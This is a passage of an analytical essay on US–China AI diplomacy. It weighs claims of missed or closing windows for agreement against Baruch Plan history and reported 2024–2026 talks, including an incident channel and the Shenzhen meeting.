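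Zaidi and Dafoe warned readers not to rely on the outcome of a single case, particularly one with little historical work on the Soviet side. They thought readers could learn more from how leaders formed their beliefs and responded to information.

The lesson of the Baruch Plan also depends on why Moscow refused it, and writers on AI disagree about that. *Cold War to Code War*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 work that Hatz reviewed, concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. If ControlAI is right, negotiators should look for terms that make the loss of sovereignty easier to accept. If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, they should avoid terms that lock in one country's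 lead. If Holloway is right, better terms would not have helped, and the lesson is mostly about Stalin.

There is some evidence that the terms were lopsided. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had to reveal anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their atomic research and of their uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. But a leader who would have refused fair terms also had reason to refuse unfair ones, so one refusal can't show whether the Soviets would have accepted a fairer plan.

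Even proof that Stalin would have agreed in 1945 would not by itself show that a rival would agree to a deal on AI. Some of the differences between the bomb and AI that Zaidi and Dafoe list make an AI agreement harder: private companies lead the research, outsiders find it harder to verify what a country is doing, and there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, as there is with bombs once a country can be sure of retaliating. Other differences make an agreement easier. The great powers now know more about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that these powers' interests were less directly opposed than those of Washington and Moscow in 1945.

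Hatz defended comparing AI with nuclear weapons against critics who think the two technologies are too different. She found that most authors use nuclear history for purposes that don't require a close match, such as learning which approaches fail or getting ambitious proposals taken seriously. This is a good defence, and it means that most of the doubts about 1945 don't affect those uses. Bohr's idea of opening laboratories to foreign scientists might be worth suggesting to Beijing even if Stalin would certainly have refused it, but that history isn't evidence that Beijing would accept.

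### What would Beijing have accepted, and when?

The complaint that talks have come too late needs evidence about what Beijing would have accepted. General statements of goodwill provide little of it, because a government can want to reduce a risk and still reject every specific measure its rival would accept. In February 2024, The Diplomat's opinion article *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* asserted that China had "the desire, foundation, and expertise" to help reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, argued that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers. As Biden's former national security adviser, he was also writing about a policy he had helped to run. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, made a similar appeal in *America and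 China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

A testable version of the complaint would be that Beijing would have accepted specific terms if Washington had offered them in a specific month. The record of official contacts helps test that claim for some terms but is useless for others.

Kissinger and Allison got much of what they had asked for within about five weeks. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024 the two presidents agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in what Sullivan called their first substantive joint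 statement on AI and national security.

Since Washington did ask, critics have to argue that it asked for the wrong things or gave up too soon.

The most useful evidence comes from September 2026. On the 20th, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent had kept American chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week the two sides had agreed on an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed on a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).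 "Super intelligence" in these titles is the Trump administration's term for AI.

Unlike with Stimson's proposal, historians here have a dated offer and an answer to it. Beijing accepted the channel without getting any relief from the chip controls, which makes it more likely that Beijing would have accepted the same offer earlier. But by 2026 AI was more powerful, the two countries had a trade truce to protect, and the United States had a different president.

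Suppose someone put the chance that Beijing would have accepted an incident channel in 2024 at 50 per cent. If Beijing would have accepted one then, the chance that it would also accept one in 2026 was perhaps 95 per cent. If not, the chance might still have been 50 per cent. Beijing's acceptance in 2026 should then raise the estimate for 2024 from 50 per cent to about 66. These figures are guesses, and others may reasonably prefer different ones.

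An incident channel also requires very little of either government. A government that wanted safer AI would accept one, and so would a government that only wanted to know when its rival was in trouble. Beijing's consent is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would have let foreigners inspect its AI companies or limit what they build. Neither government is known to have offered the other such limits, so nothing in this record supports the claim that they missed a chance to agree on them.

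Events in November suggest Beijing would not make chip access a condition for talking. On 16 November the American government issued rules to stop Chinese companies renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Xi had other reasons to keep the meeting, since he was hosting an international summit that week and the trade truce was due to expire in January.

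Critics also need to say what counts as the start of talks. If the meeting in Geneva counts, they began in May 2024. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September 2026 meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. In mid-November, The Straits Times still carried a Bloomberg report that the first dialogue had yet to happen. A later start date makes the delay look longer, so critics and defenders of Washington can each choose the date that suits their case.

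UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue to take the stage") reports that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September talks and that the two governments set the next round for 27 November. Bessent had earlier said that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, as summarised by Hatz, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies takes a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Sharing real testing methods would carry that risk, so it would be a better test of intentions than an incident channel, for which a government need only name an official to call.

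On this evidence, Washington and Beijing could plausibly have agreed on an incident channel in 2024 or 2025, though nobody has shown that they would have. The complaint that Washington should at least have asked is strongest for 2025, after the Geneva talks had lapsed. Washington had little to lose by proposing an exchange of warnings. If the burden of proof depends on how much a government stood to lose by asking, officials owe an explanation if they didn't propose one. Washington had more to lose by proposing limits on AI development itself, and critics have no evidence of how Beijing would have answered, so they have much more to prove.

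### Is a chance about to close?

People who warn that a chance will close are making a forecast, so no archive can yet confirm or refute it. They can still explain what will close it and when. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, written in October 2023, does this better than most such warnings. It argued that restraints had to come before countries built AI into their security systems and before machines began "to set their own objectives". Some experts expected machines to do so within five years, or by about October 2028.

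Their historical examples suggest the opposite, however. Washington and Moscow already had large arsenals when they agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in 1968 to stop other countries getting the bomb, and in 1972 to limit missile defences. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that the 1968 treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and Zaidi and Dafoe listed equal military strength among the things that might have made a bargain easier in 1945. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 may have ended the chance of a central atomic authority while making the later treaties more likely. If AI follows the same pattern, a modest agreement could become easier as China catches up.

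Kissinger and Allison answered this by arguing that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count missiles, but AI is digital and its use is hard to observe. They also thought AI was spreading too fast for negotiations that lasted decades. They may be right, in which case waiting would be a mistake, but nuclear history can't show that they are, because their argument depends on these differences.

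Governments can decide whether to ask without settling this disagreement. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 points and each attempt subtracts 5. The chance of success is 20 per cent now and, if the optimists about waiting are right, 30 per cent in five years. Asking only now is worth (0.2 × 100) − 5, or 15 points. Asking only in five years is worth (0.3 × 100) − 5, or 25. But a government that asks now and fails can usually ask again. If the first failure does no lasting damage, asking now and planning to ask again in five years after a failure is worth 15 + (0.8 × 25), or 35 points.

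Waiting is therefore the better choice only if an early failure would greatly reduce the later chance of success, in this example from 30 per cent to below 17.5 per cent. There can be a case for asking now even if the opportunity isn't about to close, as long as a failed first attempt wouldn't reduce the second's chances that much.

The Baruch Plan shows how a first attempt might do that. It was a public proposal, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American negotiators thought it important that Moscow be blamed if the talks failed. The private conversation that Kissinger and Allison wanted between Biden and Xi would have carried less of this danger. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined past attempts to restrict weapons and concluded, more hopefully, that concrete steps taken now could improve the chances of controlling military AI later.

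A warning with no date is hard to judge, because people can repeat it every year without being proved wrong. Three years after Kissinger and Allison wrote of a narrow window, officials were still arranging a regular dialogue. The window may have been wider than Kissinger and Allison thought, or it may already have closed without anyone noticing, and they didn't say how to tell.

### Would early talks have been useless or harmful?

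Opponents of talks also make a counterfactual claim. If they say that a serious American offer in 2024 would have achieved nothing, they are claiming to know how Beijing would have answered. They need the same kind of evidence as people who say Beijing would have accepted.

One version of the argument is that a technological lead protects a country better than an agreement. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the "best protection" against foreign AI was for American companies to keep their "substantial lead", and called them "our shield" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). In July, Trump had said more starkly that whoever won the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Greminger criticised that remark.

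If Trump meant this literally, his government might prefer winning the race to any agreement that limited it. There would then be no missed opportunity in Larson's sense, however willing Beijing was. But his public statements are a poor guide to what he would accept. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports him saying that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports him saying after meeting Xi that they both wanted regulation.

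Relying on a lead also requires a good estimate of how long it will last, and American officials estimated badly in the 1940s. Many thought that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb that decade. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year. Bessent said in an interview that China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The mistake in the 1940s doesn't make his estimate wrong, and he may well be right. But anyone who says that the lead made talks unnecessary also has to defend the estimate of how long it will last.

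The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that AI talks with a rival are useless. Kissinger and Allison dismissed calls for a pause in AI development and for a global regulator partly because they resembled nuclear proposals that had failed. But if the Baruch Plan failed for as many reasons as Zaidi and Dafoe thought, some of those reasons may not apply to talks with China. The plan's failure is even weaker evidence against a small measure such as an incident channel, which wouldn't require anyone to give up a weapon.

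The claim that talks do harm depends on a chain of events, and each step needs evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe described several dangers that talks posed to the United States in 1945 and 1946. Talks could have reduced the bomb's diplomatic value while they lasted, slowed American work on it, revealed a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, or raised public hopes that the government would later disappoint. At least one danger was real, because Byrnes offended Britain and especially France by bargaining directly with Moscow in December 1945.

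But as with Dulles's fears for the European army, we should count only the harm that talks would have added. In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had developed the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it was especially helpful to Soviet scientists. Groves, who opposed sharing atomic secrets, had supported publication because he wanted to justify the cost of the project and mark out what people could safely discuss. Anyone who argues that negotiators would have given away secrets has to show which ones the Soviets weren't already getting from American publications or their own spies.

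The AI talks provide a small test of this claim. If talking to Beijing made Washington reluctant to restrict Chinese access to chips, some reluctance should have followed the September agreement. But Washington tightened the restrictions seven weeks later, just days before Trump met Xi. Evidently, talks on an incident channel don't necessarily weaken export controls. A more ambitious negotiation might, because Beijing would expect something in return for accepting limits, and relief from those controls is an obvious request.

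### What could people write down now?

Nobody yet knows how the rivalry over AI will end, so the people involved can still record their judgments before hindsight bias affects them. The Shenzhen meeting shows how unclear an agreement can be when they don't. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. In one interview, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An AI system that chose targets on its own during a battle would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control.

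Historians have a similar problem with Potsdam, where they must reconstruct Truman's remark to Stalin from several people's memories. They will have the same problem with Shenzhen unless someone in the room wrote down what was said.

Officials could start by recording the exact terms they offer and what they leave out. The reports of Bessent's proposal in September are a useful beginning because they give a date and mention that it did not cover chip controls. A fuller record would include what he was authorised to concede if Beijing said no. Historians have looked for this kind of instruction in the Soviet files on 1952.

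When a government refuses an offer, its officials could record why, and what would have changed the answer. If Beijing declined to exchange testing methods, it might object to the exchange itself, to disclosing its methods first, or to doing either while the chip controls remained. Writers still argue about which kind of objection defeated the Baruch Plan. The reason a government gives its rival may be a pretext, so a private note from its own discussions would be much better evidence than its public reply.

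Forecasts need dates, numbers and clear terms. Kissinger and Allison had talked to scientists in both governments and were "confident" that discussions between the two countries could be "highly productive". They were well placed to judge, but they didn't define "productive", so nobody can tell from the Geneva talks whether they were wrong. A more useful forecast would compare two policies. For example, an analyst might estimate a 30 per cent chance that Beijing will share its testing methods within a year if Washington shares its own first, and a 5 per cent chance if Washington waits for Beijing to go first.

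Washington can follow only one of these policies, so we can check only half of the forecast. But an analyst who makes fifty such forecasts will build a record on the policies governments choose. If those estimates prove accurate, the analyst's opinion about the untried policies deserves more weight than a memoir written thirty years later.

Governments have good reason to keep much of this secret, since a rival who knew their minimum terms would offer nothing better. They could seal the papers for fifteen or twenty years, though officials who know the papers will be opened may write them to make themselves look good. Scholars and former officials who take part in unofficial talks have fewer secrets to protect and could publish their forecasts now.

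Opponents of talks should do the same. An official who thinks negotiating with Beijing will slow American companies could write down how many months of delay to expect and how to measure it.
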